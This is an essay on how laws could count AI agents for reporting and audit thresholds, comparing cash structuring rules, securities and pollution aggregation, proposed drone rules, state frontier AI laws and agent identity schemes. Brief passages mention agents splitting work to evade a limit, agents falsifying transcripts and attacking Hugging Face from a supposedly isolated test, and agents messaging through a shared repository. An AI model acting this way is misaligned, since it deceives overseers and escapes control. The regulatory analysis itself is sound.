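No legislature appears to have made it an offence to divide work among AI agents to avoid a report. To see how such a law might work, suppose a company must notify a regulator whenever it uses more than 100 agents on one job in a day, with each run counting as one agent. A company with a job that needs 270 runs could do it in three batches of 90.

The closest equivalent of same-day aggregation would be to add up all the runs that descend from one root task. The total would then stay the same however the software divided the 270 runs among subagents. But an employee could type three requests instead of one, which would create three root tasks. The rule would also have to add these together if they served the same job, and someone would need to know that they did.

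In the cash system, banks watch for splitting. They have their own records and face penalties if they fail to report. A model supplier could do the same for agents, since it sees the requests and sends the bills. But if a company bought 90 runs from each of three suppliers, each supplier would see only its own share, like a bank whose customer also uses two others. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no supplier to watch it. Regulators would also need customer identification and common-control tests to connect accounts under different names.

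The length of the counting period matters more for agents than for cash. If the count restarts at midnight, the company can run 90 agents at 11 p.m. and 90 more an hour later. A rolling 24-hour period would prevent this. With a rolling week, the company would have to wait at least two weeks between its first batch and its third, which may be acceptable for archiving old invoices but not for answering customers.

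An unadjusted agent threshold would also go out of date much faster. Inflation took about fifty years to raise the equivalent of $10,000 to $72,880, a little over sevenfold. If the number of agents that companies use for an ordinary job doubled every year, it would grow by as much in less than three years, and regulators would soon be receiving reports about routine work.

### Inferring purpose from a design

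If a company spreads its runs over enough days or suppliers to escape the addition rule, the regulator would have to show that it did so to avoid a report. This is harder to show than with cash, because people have few ordinary reasons to divide $27,000 in cash into three. Engineers routinely divide work among agents because several agents can finish sooner, each can concentrate on less material, and a failure in one need not ruin the others' work.

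Batch size is weaker evidence of evasion when many innocent companies use the same sizes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 companies are avoiding the report, and all 50 use batches of 90 to 99 agents. If only 1% of the other 950 use batches of that size, about five in six of the companies using them are guilty. If 20% do, because such batches are convenient, that adds 190 innocent companies, and only about one in five is guilty, even though the guilty companies behave the same way in both cases.

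Better evidence would show that the design responded to the rule. Software teams usually keep dated records of every change to their code. If a company reduced its largest batch from 270 to 99 in the week the rule took effect, its conduct would look much like that of the man who took $100 off each stack. The evidence would be even stronger if the legislature later lowered the limit to 50 and the company's batches fell to 49.

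A legislature could make this evidence easier to interpret by choosing an unusual number. Engineers and suppliers like round limits, so a company might cap its batches at 99 because its supplier rejects the hundredth request, much as Dehko's insurance happened to stop at $10,000. Almost nobody would have an innocent reason to stop at 136, so a cluster just below a limit of 137 would be much stronger evidence of deliberate splitting. An unusual limit would not help catch companies that stop well below it, at 110 for example.

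Internal messages would be the equivalent of Paul's conversation with the detective. A manager's message to "keep it under the reporting limit" would show the purpose, and so could an instruction to an agent. But an agent that plans its own work might read about the limit and divide a job to stay under it without anyone asking. The cash offence requires a person with that purpose, and in this case there might not be one. A rule could instead hold the controller responsible for knowingly letting the behaviour continue. The agent's transcript might show why it divided the job, but agents can falsify transcripts, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

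The regulator could also ask whether the split had any technical purpose. An expert could run the job both ways and compare the time, cost and error rate. If three batches on three days took longer, cost more and gave no better results, the company would have to explain why it split the job. This evidence is weaker than a message showing intent, because engineers often design things badly without trying to avoid a threshold.

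### Whether a purpose test can work

An obvious objection to a purpose test for agents is that it will catch either innocent designs or nobody. If regulators can infer purpose from the size and timing of batches, they will accuse companies that were only trying to make their software work. If they need a confession or an incriminating email, a company with a competent lawyer will never produce one. It could even buy software that limits every batch to 99 by default, so that nobody at the company chooses the limit.

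Experience with cash supports the first half of the objection more than the second. Hinders, Dehko and the inspector general's sample show how easily investigators mistake a pattern for a crime, or a harmless crime for a serious one. But prosecutors did win convictions when they had good evidence of purpose, and companies leave more records than a person splitting cash deposits. The cash offence also covers people who help others to structure, so a similar rule for agents could apply to a software maker that chose the default setting to keep its customers below the limit.

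Regulators could reduce the harm from wrongly penalizing a company by keeping the penalty small. A company found to have split a job to avoid a report might have to file the report late and pay a fee, but could keep its agents running during any appeal. An innocent company would lose some time and money, whereas Dehko, before any court had heard him, lost cash that his shop needed.

But a small penalty deters only when the saving is small or the chance of detection is high. If a company saves $100,000 by splitting its agents and regulators can prove purpose in one case out of ten, the penalty must exceed $1 million before splitting loses money on average. Fines that large would bring back the danger to innocent companies. A purpose test is therefore reasonable for protecting a cheap duty such as filing a notice, but an expensive duty such as an annual audit needs a total that splitting can't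 change.

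## Adding up everything one company controls

Some American laws add separate activities together regardless of why they were separated. To apply such an aggregation rule, a regulator has to show only that some fact, such as a common owner, connects the activities. Choosing that fact is difficult because common control, a common project, a shared site and closeness in time can each give a different total for the same agents.

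Suppose a bank is replacing its payments software, and the bank and three other companies each run 40 agents on the job. A developer of AI models is writing the new software, and its wholly owned subsidiary is testing it. A contractor working for the developer is converting old records. The bank rents the developer's model through a cloud service and uses its own agents to check the results. All 160 agents run on that model. Suppose also that a law requires an annual audit of anyone with 100 or more agents.

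### Common control

The US securities rule on large traders combines the trades in all the accounts that one person or company controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it as Rule 13h-1 in 2011 to identify who was behind heavy trading. It applies to anyone whose trades in listed securities reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. A fund manager who trades $8 million through each of three brokers on one day has reached $24 million, even though each broker handled only $8 million. Purchases and sales both count, so buying $12 million of shares and selling them for the same amount that day also adds up to $24 million.

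An account counts if the manager, or a company the manager controls, decides what it trades, even if someone else owns it. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through ownership, contract or otherwise, and the SEC presumes it at 25% of the voting shares. The manager has to add up the accounts, since nobody else knows about all of them. It must then register with the SEC and identify itself to its brokers, whose records the SEC can check.

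By this definition the developer controls its subsidiary, so it has 80 agents and needs no audit. It doesn't control the bank. It probably doesn't control the contractor either, because it can say how the records should be converted but not how the contractor should run its business. If the rule were based on who directs the agents' work instead of who directs the company, the contractor's 40 agents could count too. The total would then be 120, and the developer would need the audit.

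A rule could go further and count every agent a company can stop. The developer could stop all 160 by withdrawing access to its model. But it could do the same to every other customer, so its count would cover its whole business, and each customer's agents would count twice, once for the customer and once for the developer. The power to stop agents is a good reason to require an emergency shutdown procedure, but the number of agents a company directs is a better measure of how much it uses them.

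Shared ownership can also cause double counting. If three firms each own a third of a joint venture with 90 agents, all 90 count toward each firm's total under the 25% presumption. This does little harm if the firms only have to register, but with a charge of $500 per agent, they would pay $135,000 in total for agents that should cost $45,000.

### A common project

Air-pollution law adds up changes to a factory or power plant when they belong to one project. A large plant may need a permit before it makes a change that significantly increases its emissions. For nitrogen oxides, a significant increase is 40 tons a year. An owner planning an expansion that adds 60 tons a year could try to avoid the permit by presenting it as three changes of 20 tons each.

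The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts nominally separate changes as one project if they are "substantially related", either technically or economically. It published this test in 2009, suspended it for reconsideration and confirmed it in 2018. A new furnace and the larger fan it needs would normally count as one project. Two changes are not related merely because they happen in the same year, and the EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated. The test is the agency's interpretation of the word "project", which the regulation leaves open on this point.

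All 160 agents in the bank's case serve one project, so this test covers the contractor and the bank without anyone having to work out who controls whom. But the payments project involves four companies and has no obvious one to audit, unlike a polluting plant, whose operator applies for the permit. Lawmakers could choose the bank because it ordered the work. The bank would then have to ask the developer how many agents the subsidiary and the contractor were using, and could do little to check the answer.

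A software project also has less clear boundaries than a furnace. If the bank's agents go on to correct errors in the new software every night, the project may never end. The EPA's three-year presumption would be far too long for work that agents can finish in a week, though a shorter one could give companies some certainty. Adding up the runs that descend from one root task applies a project test on a small scale, and this is easier because the software can record the connection.

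### A shared site or system

A farm that confines 1,000 or more beef cattle is a large feeding operation under federal water-pollution law, and needs a permit if it discharges waste into protected waters. According to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, operations under common ownership count as one "if they adjoin each other" or share an area or system for disposing of waste. Two sites of 600 cattle with the same owner therefore count as one large operation of 1,200 if both drain into the same pond, even if they are miles apart.

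The rule counts farms together only if they have the same owner and are physically connected. Neighbouring farms with different owners count separately, as do distant farms that share an owner but not a waste system. The rule requires a physical connection because an overflowing pond can do more damage if it holds manure from 1,200 cattle rather than 600.

The federal rule doesn't define "adjoin", according to Iowa Farm Bureau's *When are livestock sites deemed to be one animal feeding operation?* Iowa law sets distances instead. Open feedlots under common ownership or management count as one if they are less than 1,250 feet apart and at least one was built after 17 July 2002. That distance is easy to measure, but a farmer can avoid the rule by building 1,250 feet away. Iowa's definition of common management excludes a livestock company's control over farms that raise animals for it under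 contract. A similar exception for AI agents would keep the contractor's 40 agents out of the developer's total even if the developer directed all of them.

For agents, the equivalent of the pond might be a workspace where they can read one another's messages or change the same files. Suppose the developer, its subsidiary and the bank share such a workspace, while the contractor uses its own. The total is still 80 with the ownership condition, but it rises to 120 without it because the bank's agents also count.

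Dropping the requirement of common control would let a regulator add up the 500 agents that fifty small firms coordinate through a shared service, which a control test would count separately for each firm. The definition of a system would have to be narrow, though, because thousands of unrelated companies use the same cloud provider, and that alone does not make their agents one system.

Separating two workspaces also costs much less than digging a second waste pond. The low cost matters less if the separation is real, because agents that can't exchange messages or files are less able to coordinate. A company that divides its workspace to escape the rule may therefore also reduce the danger. A regulator would need to check that no other channel connects the workspaces, such as the shared software repository that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

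### A fixed period

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. At a factory with 150 workers, a mass layoff is at least 50 job losses within 30 days. An employer might try to stay below that threshold by dismissing 30 people on 1 March and another 30 on 15 May, but the law adds up layoffs that happen close together and would generally count all 60.

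The Act counts the two groups together because they lost their jobs at one site within 90 days. To have them counted separately, the employer must show that the layoffs resulted from "separate and distinct actions and causes" and were not an attempt to evade the law. It might show that the March layoffs followed the loss of a customer and the May layoffs followed a flood. The employer's purpose still matters, but the employer has to disprove evasion, whereas in a structuring case the prosecutor has to prove it. Workers who should have had notice can sue for up to 60 days' back pay, so the people most likely to know about both layoffs have a reason to bring the case.

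Counting over a period of time doesn't add different companies' agents together. In the bank example, each of the four companies still has 40 agents, unless they repeat the work. If the developer starts 40 new agents each month for three months, it has 120 runs under a rule that counts over 90 days.

The unit has to be something that happens once, such as a layoff or a run. Adding up the number of instances running each day would count an instance 90 times if it ran for the full 90 days. The cash rule also adds up events, but it covers a single day and doesn't let the customer show that the events were unrelated.

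| Test | Whose agents count together | Largest total | Audit at 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Developer and subsidiary | 80 | No |
| Direction of the agents' work | Developer, subsidiary and contractor | 120 | Yes |
| Power to stop the agents | All four companies | 160 | Yes |
| Common project | All four companies | 160 | Yes |
| Shared workspace, any owner | Developer, subsidiary and bank | 120 | Yes |
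| Shared workspace and common ownership | Developer and subsidiary | 80 | No |
| 90 days, if each company starts one batch | Each company separately | 40 | No |

Existing laws usually combine these tests. The livestock rule uses ownership and site, and the layoff rule uses employer, site and period. A sensible rule for agents might add up all the runs that one company directs within any 30 days, including runs by its subsidiaries and by contractors following its instructions. The company could have two jobs counted separately by showing that they were unrelated. This would keep companies from staying under a threshold by splitting runs among subsidiaries or over time, without requiring anyone to count a customer's agents.

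### Drone fleets

The closest analogy for autonomous machines is a set of drone rules, known as Part 108, that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025. They would cover drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two kinds of authorisation: a permit for lower-risk operations with limited fleets, and a certificate for operations with larger fleets or other higher risks. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the proposed limits on active aircraft.

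| Operation | Most active aircraft under a permit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | Certificate |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | Certificate |
| Civic interest, under a government contract | 25 | Certificate |
| Agriculture | 10 | Certificate |
| Demonstrations | 50 | No certificate available |
| Training | 10 | No certificate available |
| Recreation | 1 | No certificate available |
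| Flight testing | No limit | Not applicable |

A delivery company with more than 100 drones would need a certificate, which would involve a formal safety management system, an FAA-accepted training programme, validation tests and closer supervision. Besides capping fleet size, a delivery permit would limit drones to 55 pounds and confine them to areas no denser than the suburbs, according to Supply Chain Dive.

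None of these numbers is law yet. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. The statutory deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

Drones are much easier to count than agents, since each has a body and a registration number, but the proposal must still define which ones count. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce explains that an active aircraft is one in use and listed on the permit application, and suggests that a pool of registered drones might suit operators better. A company could then own 300 drones and fly any 100 of them while the others charged. An agent rule would also have to choose between counting the instances running at one moment and counting all those that ran during the month.

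The proposed drone rule allows each operator one permit for each type of operation. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) warn that one person might get around this limit by splitting a fleet among several permitted businesses. A farmer with 30 spraying drones could set up three companies with ten each. The association would bar anyone from supervising more than one operation at the same time.

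That remedy ties the count to a person, and adding people is harder than setting up companies. It would probably stop a farmer who does all the supervising himself, but a large delivery business could hire more supervisors. Adding up the fleets of companies under common control would work against both.

Drone operators also object to the sudden change in duties. In *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff?*, Zoldi reports fears that the cost of adding one drone above the limit would stop small companies from growing. Critics also call fleet size a poor proxy for risk, because a company with 100 drones in the countryside may endanger fewer people than a smaller fleet over a city. The FAA's proposal partly addresses this by setting different limits for different kinds of work and restricting flights over crowded areas.

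A rule for agents could likewise set a lower limit for agents that can move money than for agents that summarise documents. In the bank's case, the choice of limit could matter more than whether the four companies' totals are added together. On its own, each company would not cross a limit of 100, like the one for deliveries, but would cross a limit of 25, like the one for surveying.

### Revenue and affiliates in state AI laws

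State laws on frontier AI already add up revenue across related companies, but not agents. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares its controller, whether directly or through other companies.

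If a developer earned $450 million last year and its subsidiary earned $100 million from other customers, the total is $550 million and the developer counts as large. Moving the training work into a new company with no sales wouldn't change that, because the parent's revenue would still count. The definition doesn't give a percentage for control. An investor with 30% of a laboratory's voting shares would be presumed to control it under the securities rule, but it is less certain whether the investor would control it under SB 53.

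A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year, regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Frontier developers of every size must produce transparency reports and incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue test and also includes affiliates. Large developers will have to register with the state and publish their frameworks. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

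The original New York test would have covered a laboratory that spends $2 billion on research and sells nothing, once enough of that money had gone into training. The revenue test covers that laboratory only if an affiliate has enough revenue. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a developer with no revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

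Illinois's SB 315 places similar duties on large frontier developers and, like the New York law, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028. Because an audit costs far more than a notice, the Illinois law gives companies the most reason to stay below the threshold, so its treatment of affiliates matters most.

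The 160 agents don't affect who has these duties. The developer has them if it has trained a large enough model and its group earns enough, whether it runs 40 agents or none. The bank may earn far more than the developer, but it has never trained a frontier model, so it would have no duties under these laws even if it ran 40,000 agents.

### The case for regulating developers as entities

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply because of what a company is like, and not because of a particular model or use. They don't say how strict such laws should be. Their argument rests on five premises:

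1. Regulation has to begin before anyone can show that a model is dangerous, because one of its main tasks is to help governments and the public find out. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.
2. Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It still outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it was trained to reason before answering, which uses more computing power for each answer.
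3. Many risks don't come from any single model. An employee could sabotage a safety system, or hundreds of small models could work together. One model might be a capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons, while another has the knowledge but can do little with it.
4. Rules about uses burden the wrong people. A customer can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a Texas bill, HB 1709, might have required a business to assess the risks of advertising a job on social media.
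5. Companies are easier to identify than models and change more slowly. In 2025 only five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems, and courts and regulators have long experience of dealing with companies.

Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending removes much of the delay in the revenue test. They also consider a law that would be triggered by a company's model but regulate the whole company, which they think could be a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53, signed less than three months later, works roughly this way but adds a revenue test.

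The point about risks from several models is the most persuasive one when applied to agents. A duty on OpenAI as a company would have covered the agents that together attacked Hugging Face, without anyone having to decide whether to count them as one agent or 700.

Ball and Ramakrishnan show how such a duty could avoid questions of definition. A developer could draw the boundaries between its models however it liked, as long as a published document described how each one should behave. A rule for agents could likewise let the company group them as it chose, but require every agent to belong to a group with a published safety plan. Creating more groups would then add paperwork without reducing supervision.

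In their Texas example, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the employer as a small business, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses that used AI. This weakens the example, although a larger employer could still have had the problem.

A spending threshold raises some of the same difficulties as a compute threshold. With compute, it is unclear whether a developer should count failed training runs or the computing used to create artificial training data, and similar questions apply to research spending. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion and a company spends $1.6 billion on computers that serve both research and customers. Attributing 60% to research gives $960 million, while attributing 65% gives $1.04 billion, so the company has a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

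### Outside the corporate group

A developer could try to divide its research budget among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law already has remedies, such as the tests for common control in banking and for integrated enterprises in labour law, which are based on shared management and operations as well as ownership. They also expect evasion to be obvious because there are so few developers. This is convincing for a company that moves $600 million of research into a subsidiary. But another of their remedies, "veil piercing", usually requires a court to find that the owners abused the company's separate legal status, so arguments about purpose would return. An affiliates clause like California's is simpler because it counts the companies together from the start.

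Spending and revenue tests can miss a small company with a dangerous system. Suppose a firm with 20 employees spends $30 million adapting a model for biological research, and the result could help someone make a weapon. The firm is far below both the $1 billion spending test and the $500 million revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread this widely, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need separate rules because their systems would pose new or greater risks.

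That reply is reasonable, but their own criticism of training compute makes the problem worse. If a model as small as o1-mini can outperform much larger ones, a company may also be able to build a dangerous model cheaply. Spending is then a poor proxy for danger, just as compute is. A company threshold needs a second rule that covers particular dangerous abilities, whoever has them.

Contractors and customers are outside the group for a different reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan would include related entities "acting in concert". That might cover the contractor in the bank's case, but not the bank, which is an independent customer. The developer could still have duties for the bank's agents, such as keeping records of their use and cutting off access after serious misuse. Similarly, brokers keep records about large traders without being responsible for the traders' decisions. A regulator would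 not learn from those duties how many agents the bank runs on other suppliers' models, so the bank would need to report its own total.

Once a developer has published the weights of an open-weight model, it can neither direct nor stop the instances that other people run. A regulator would therefore learn nothing about the developer's conduct by adding those instances to the developer's total. Any duty to test the model has to apply before publication, because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards.

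The people who run the model may each have far too few agents to reach any company threshold. If 4,000 unrelated people run ten instances each, there are 40,000 agents, but no one controls more than ten. A control test correctly counts each person's agents separately while the people work independently. If they begin to coordinate, a regulator can add their agents together only under a project or shared-system test, and must first discover the connection.

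## Registers and identifiers that tie agents to a person or company

A regulator can add up a controller's agents only if it knows which agents belong to that controller. If 4,000 accounts on a cloud service each run ten agents, the accounts may belong to 4,000 people or to one person. If one person holds them all, a threshold of 100 agents should apply, but each account on its own is far below it.

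Several proposals would give agents an identifier that traces back to a person or company. They differ mainly in whether the identifier belongs to a single agent instance, a person or a new kind of company.

### One party posing as many

Computer scientists call this trick a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which studies networks where computers know one another only through the messages they exchange. Such networks often protect a file by storing copies with several participants, but this doesn't protect the file if those participants are all one machine.

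A computer can check whether two names belong to different participants by asking a trusted authority. Without one, it could require each participant to solve a different puzzle within the same few seconds, since one machine can solve only so many at once. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. Douceur showed that an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If a student's laptop must be able to pass the test, a company with 5,000 times the laptop's computing power can pass as 5,000 students.

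Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, under any number of names. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, because an attacker with enough accepted names can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority these attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

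A government is already a central authority and can check passports, but the identifier still has to lead to something that one person can't easily get many of. An email address doesn't qualify, and a company barely does in places where anyone can form one online in an afternoon. A fee makes false identities more expensive but has the same weakness as the puzzle. At $500 per identity, posing as 100 controllers costs $50,000. A large company might pay that to avoid an expensive duty, while the honest student can't afford even one identity.

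### Identifiers for instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a detailed scheme in which each identifier attaches to an instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which can also lead to information about other 747s. Someone dealing with an agent could use its ID to check whether the system has a safety certificate or to find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. After an incident, the ID could help determine whom to investigate.

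"IDs for AI Systems" explores how deployers, the companies that offer AI systems to users, could put its ID scheme into practice. It suggests that IDs are most justified where agents can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

Under this scheme, the wholesaler's six instances could each have a separate ID, but a regulator could not tell from the IDs alone that the six belong together. Each instance's record would also need to name its controller and the instance that started it. The regulator could then count six instances, one root task or one controller, depending on the duty. If a register stored only the controller's name, the regulator could not use it to count instances later.

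Copies cause more trouble than subagents because a digital credential is data, and copying an entire running agent may copy its credential too. Two instances will then present the same ID. One remedy is to make credentials expire after a few minutes and require each copy to apply for its own. Another is to keep the secret key in separate hardware that isn't duplicated with the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, focuses on linking an agent to a person. It builds on existing standards that let people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The user has one credential, the agent has another, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. A website that checks all three can tell that an agent is acting, for whom and within what limits.

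### Estonia's agent code

Estonia, where people already use a state-issued digital identity for most official business, has gone furthest towards a law that ties agents to a person or company. Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a plan for AI agent identity codes in June 2026. The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026) explains that people often have to give an AI assistant complete access to their accounts and files, and that the codes were meant to grant limited powers instead. Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) mentions that the plan also aims to track the decisions AI systems make.

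Ilves (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Built for Delegation*, says Estonia's plan would extend the country's existing system for delegating authority so that it covers agents acting for their users, without making the agents legal persons. He rejects the claim in some foreign headlines that Estonia would give bots legal rights.

Estonia's draft law is narrower than the first plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, describes a code linked to a person and stored in a shared register, where the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. The first plan would have allowed both people and companies to register agents, and each person to have several. The October version allows only individuals to register, with one agent each, and the government will see how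 this works before going further.

The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, defends the draft by pointing out that people let agents read their email, check their bank balances and buy flights, sometimes with the user's credit card details. She argues that such risks call for state regulation. She also says the codes will help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but won't give agents identities of their own.

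Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous in its current form. It advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He said the agent would also need something about as secure as an Estonian ID card to prove its identity and sign documents. If its security were weaker and users gave it broad authority, he said, the whole system could become less safe.

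This objection is sound. Without strong authentication, someone else can copy an agent's identifying code and use it, as with a car's number plate. But strong authentication would give a program that reads untrusted websites something nearly as powerful as its owner's ID card. That could be acceptable if the agent's powers were narrow and services enforced the limits, but linking a code to a person does not ensure either.

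By the deadline for comments, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved the draft; no ministry had. The cabinet approved a bill anyway on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*). Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a PR stunt (Деловые ведомости, 2026, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*). The bill still needs parliament's approval to become law.

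### One registered agent that starts others

Suppose an Estonian registers one assistant, and it starts seventeen copies of itself to fix her internet connection. If the copies may use her code, the limit of one agent per person restricts very little. The code then means "software acting for this person", and the register counts the people who use agents. Estonia has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so the register could contain at most about 1.4 million codes, however many instances were running.

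If the copies may not use the code, they have to either pass every outside action back to the registered instance, which slows them down, or act without a code. Acting without one defeats the purpose, since a website again couldn't tell whether it was dealing with her or with a machine.

The broad reading suits the government's stated aim, because a website that only needs to tell people from machines doesn't need to know how many machines there are. But it could make faults harder to trace. If she uses one company's assistant for banking and another's for shopping, both might have to share her code, and a bank couldn't tell from the code which assistant had made a suspicious payment. If each assistant had its own code, she could cancel one and keep the other.

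The register would be of little use for a size threshold. A person with 10,000 instances would have the same single code as a person with one, and the first stage leaves out companies, which run most large fleets. Registration is also optional under the draft, so a missing code would not show that an agent was doing anything wrong.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose tying agents to a company instead of an identifying code. The company, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, would be owned by people and run by AIs, and it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the registry had recorded it.

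The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, which works like the company's signature. The manager can use it to issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might receive a token to inspect settings without changing them, and another a token to spend up to $100. When an agent tries to buy something, the seller checks the token against the registry, a check that Arbel and colleagues expect to take a fraction of a second. The tokens leave a record, so investigators could trace an unauthorised connection back through each delegation to the owner.

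An agent's act legally counts as the A-corp's own only if the agent used valid credentials. The A-corp can't then argue that a subagent exceeded its instructions, because the law doesn't recognize the subagent as a separate entity. So the eighteen Claudes, and any Qwens holding credentials from the same A-corp, would count as one party however often they copied themselves.

If the A-corp causes harm, the victim can take its assets. The owners normally lose only what they invested, as with an ordinary company, although courts could hold them personally responsible for fraud or for directing the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues favour this limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They would reconsider it if experience showed that owners should bear more of the loss.

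### Why each corporation might act as one agent

Tracing acts to an owner provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. They also claim that A-corps will develop thick identity, meaning stable and coherent goals, without anyone having to examine those goals. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents need resources to achieve any goal, and above all they need compute, because without it they can't run.
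2. Agents will hold those resources through A-corps.
3. An agent that controls an A-corp's key will lose resources if it shares control with an agent that has different goals. The newcomer could spend the money on its own projects or break the law and leave the company to pay.
4. The keyholder will therefore give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.
5. Some keyholders will misjudge this. Their companies will waste money on internal conflict until they can no longer buy compute, so the survivors will be the companies that act coherently.

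In an example of the fourth step, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might first let the other copy compare prices for taxis to the airport, then let it book a taxi, and give it wider powers only after it has proved reliable.

The first step is convincing, but the second depends on enforcement. An agent that runs on its owner's cloud account doesn't need its own money to buy compute, so the threat of losing an A-corp's assets is weaker. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use won't be enough. They would eventually require agents that act publicly to use an A-corp, and businesses to check those agents' credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers in what was meant to be an isolated test, so a rule about public actions might not have required them to use an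 A-corp.

Selection also works only if failure is final. A trading company that loses all its money may disappear, but the owner of a household assistant may add $50 to its account whenever the money runs out. A badly organised A-corp could survive for years this way. Even a company that does disappear may already have done the damage that a regulator wanted to prevent.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that agents within the same A-corp will act together. Two A-corps could still share the same goals, particularly if copies of the same model run both. Like the twins, neither would then mind which of them achieved those goals, so taking one company's money would not deter the other.

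### Many thinly funded corporations

An owner could exploit this by forming many A-corps with little money in each. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and does 100 jobs a year. Each job has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, and a precaution that costs $300 per job would prevent the damage. The table compares this company with 100 A-corps that each have $10,000 and do one job a year.

| | One A-corp with $1 million | 100 A-corps with $10,000 each |
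|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution, per job | $300 | $300 |
| Most the A-corp can lose in one accident | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Average loss without the precaution, per job | $500 | $100 |
| Cheaper choice | Take the precaution | Skip it |

The owner saves $200 a job, or $20,000 a year, by splitting the company, and an accident victim then recovers a fifth of the damage. Splitting is worthwhile for the owner if each extra A-corp costs less than about $200 a year to maintain.

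Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage people from creating many companies. They also argue that running so many would interfere with a business's operations, and note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The comparison is weaker for software because A-corps can issue tokens to one another, so 100 of them could cooperate almost as easily as 100 agents in one company. A cheaper, faster registry would also make it easier to create another company.

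Human businesses have also split themselves up this way. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case about a New York taxi business. William Carlton allegedly held shares in ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. One of the cabs injured a pedestrian, and the state's highest court decided that thin funding alone did not make Carlton personally liable.

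Arbel and colleagues want courts to be less tolerant of such arrangements among A-corps. Requiring each A-corp to hold a minimum fund would be more predictable. In the example, each would need more than $30,000 for the average loss from skipping the precaution to exceed $300. But the same rule would require a householder to set aside $30,000 before an agent could fix her internet connection. Compulsory insurance would be cheaper for her, provided insurers charged careless owners more.

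Splitting weakens an agent threshold less than it weakens deterrence. Since the registry names the owners, a regulator can add up what all of one owner's A-corps do, much as the state AI laws add up affiliates' revenue. But the registry wouldn't show the number of agents, because A-corps are designed so that nobody has to count the agents inside them.

### Argentina's automated companies

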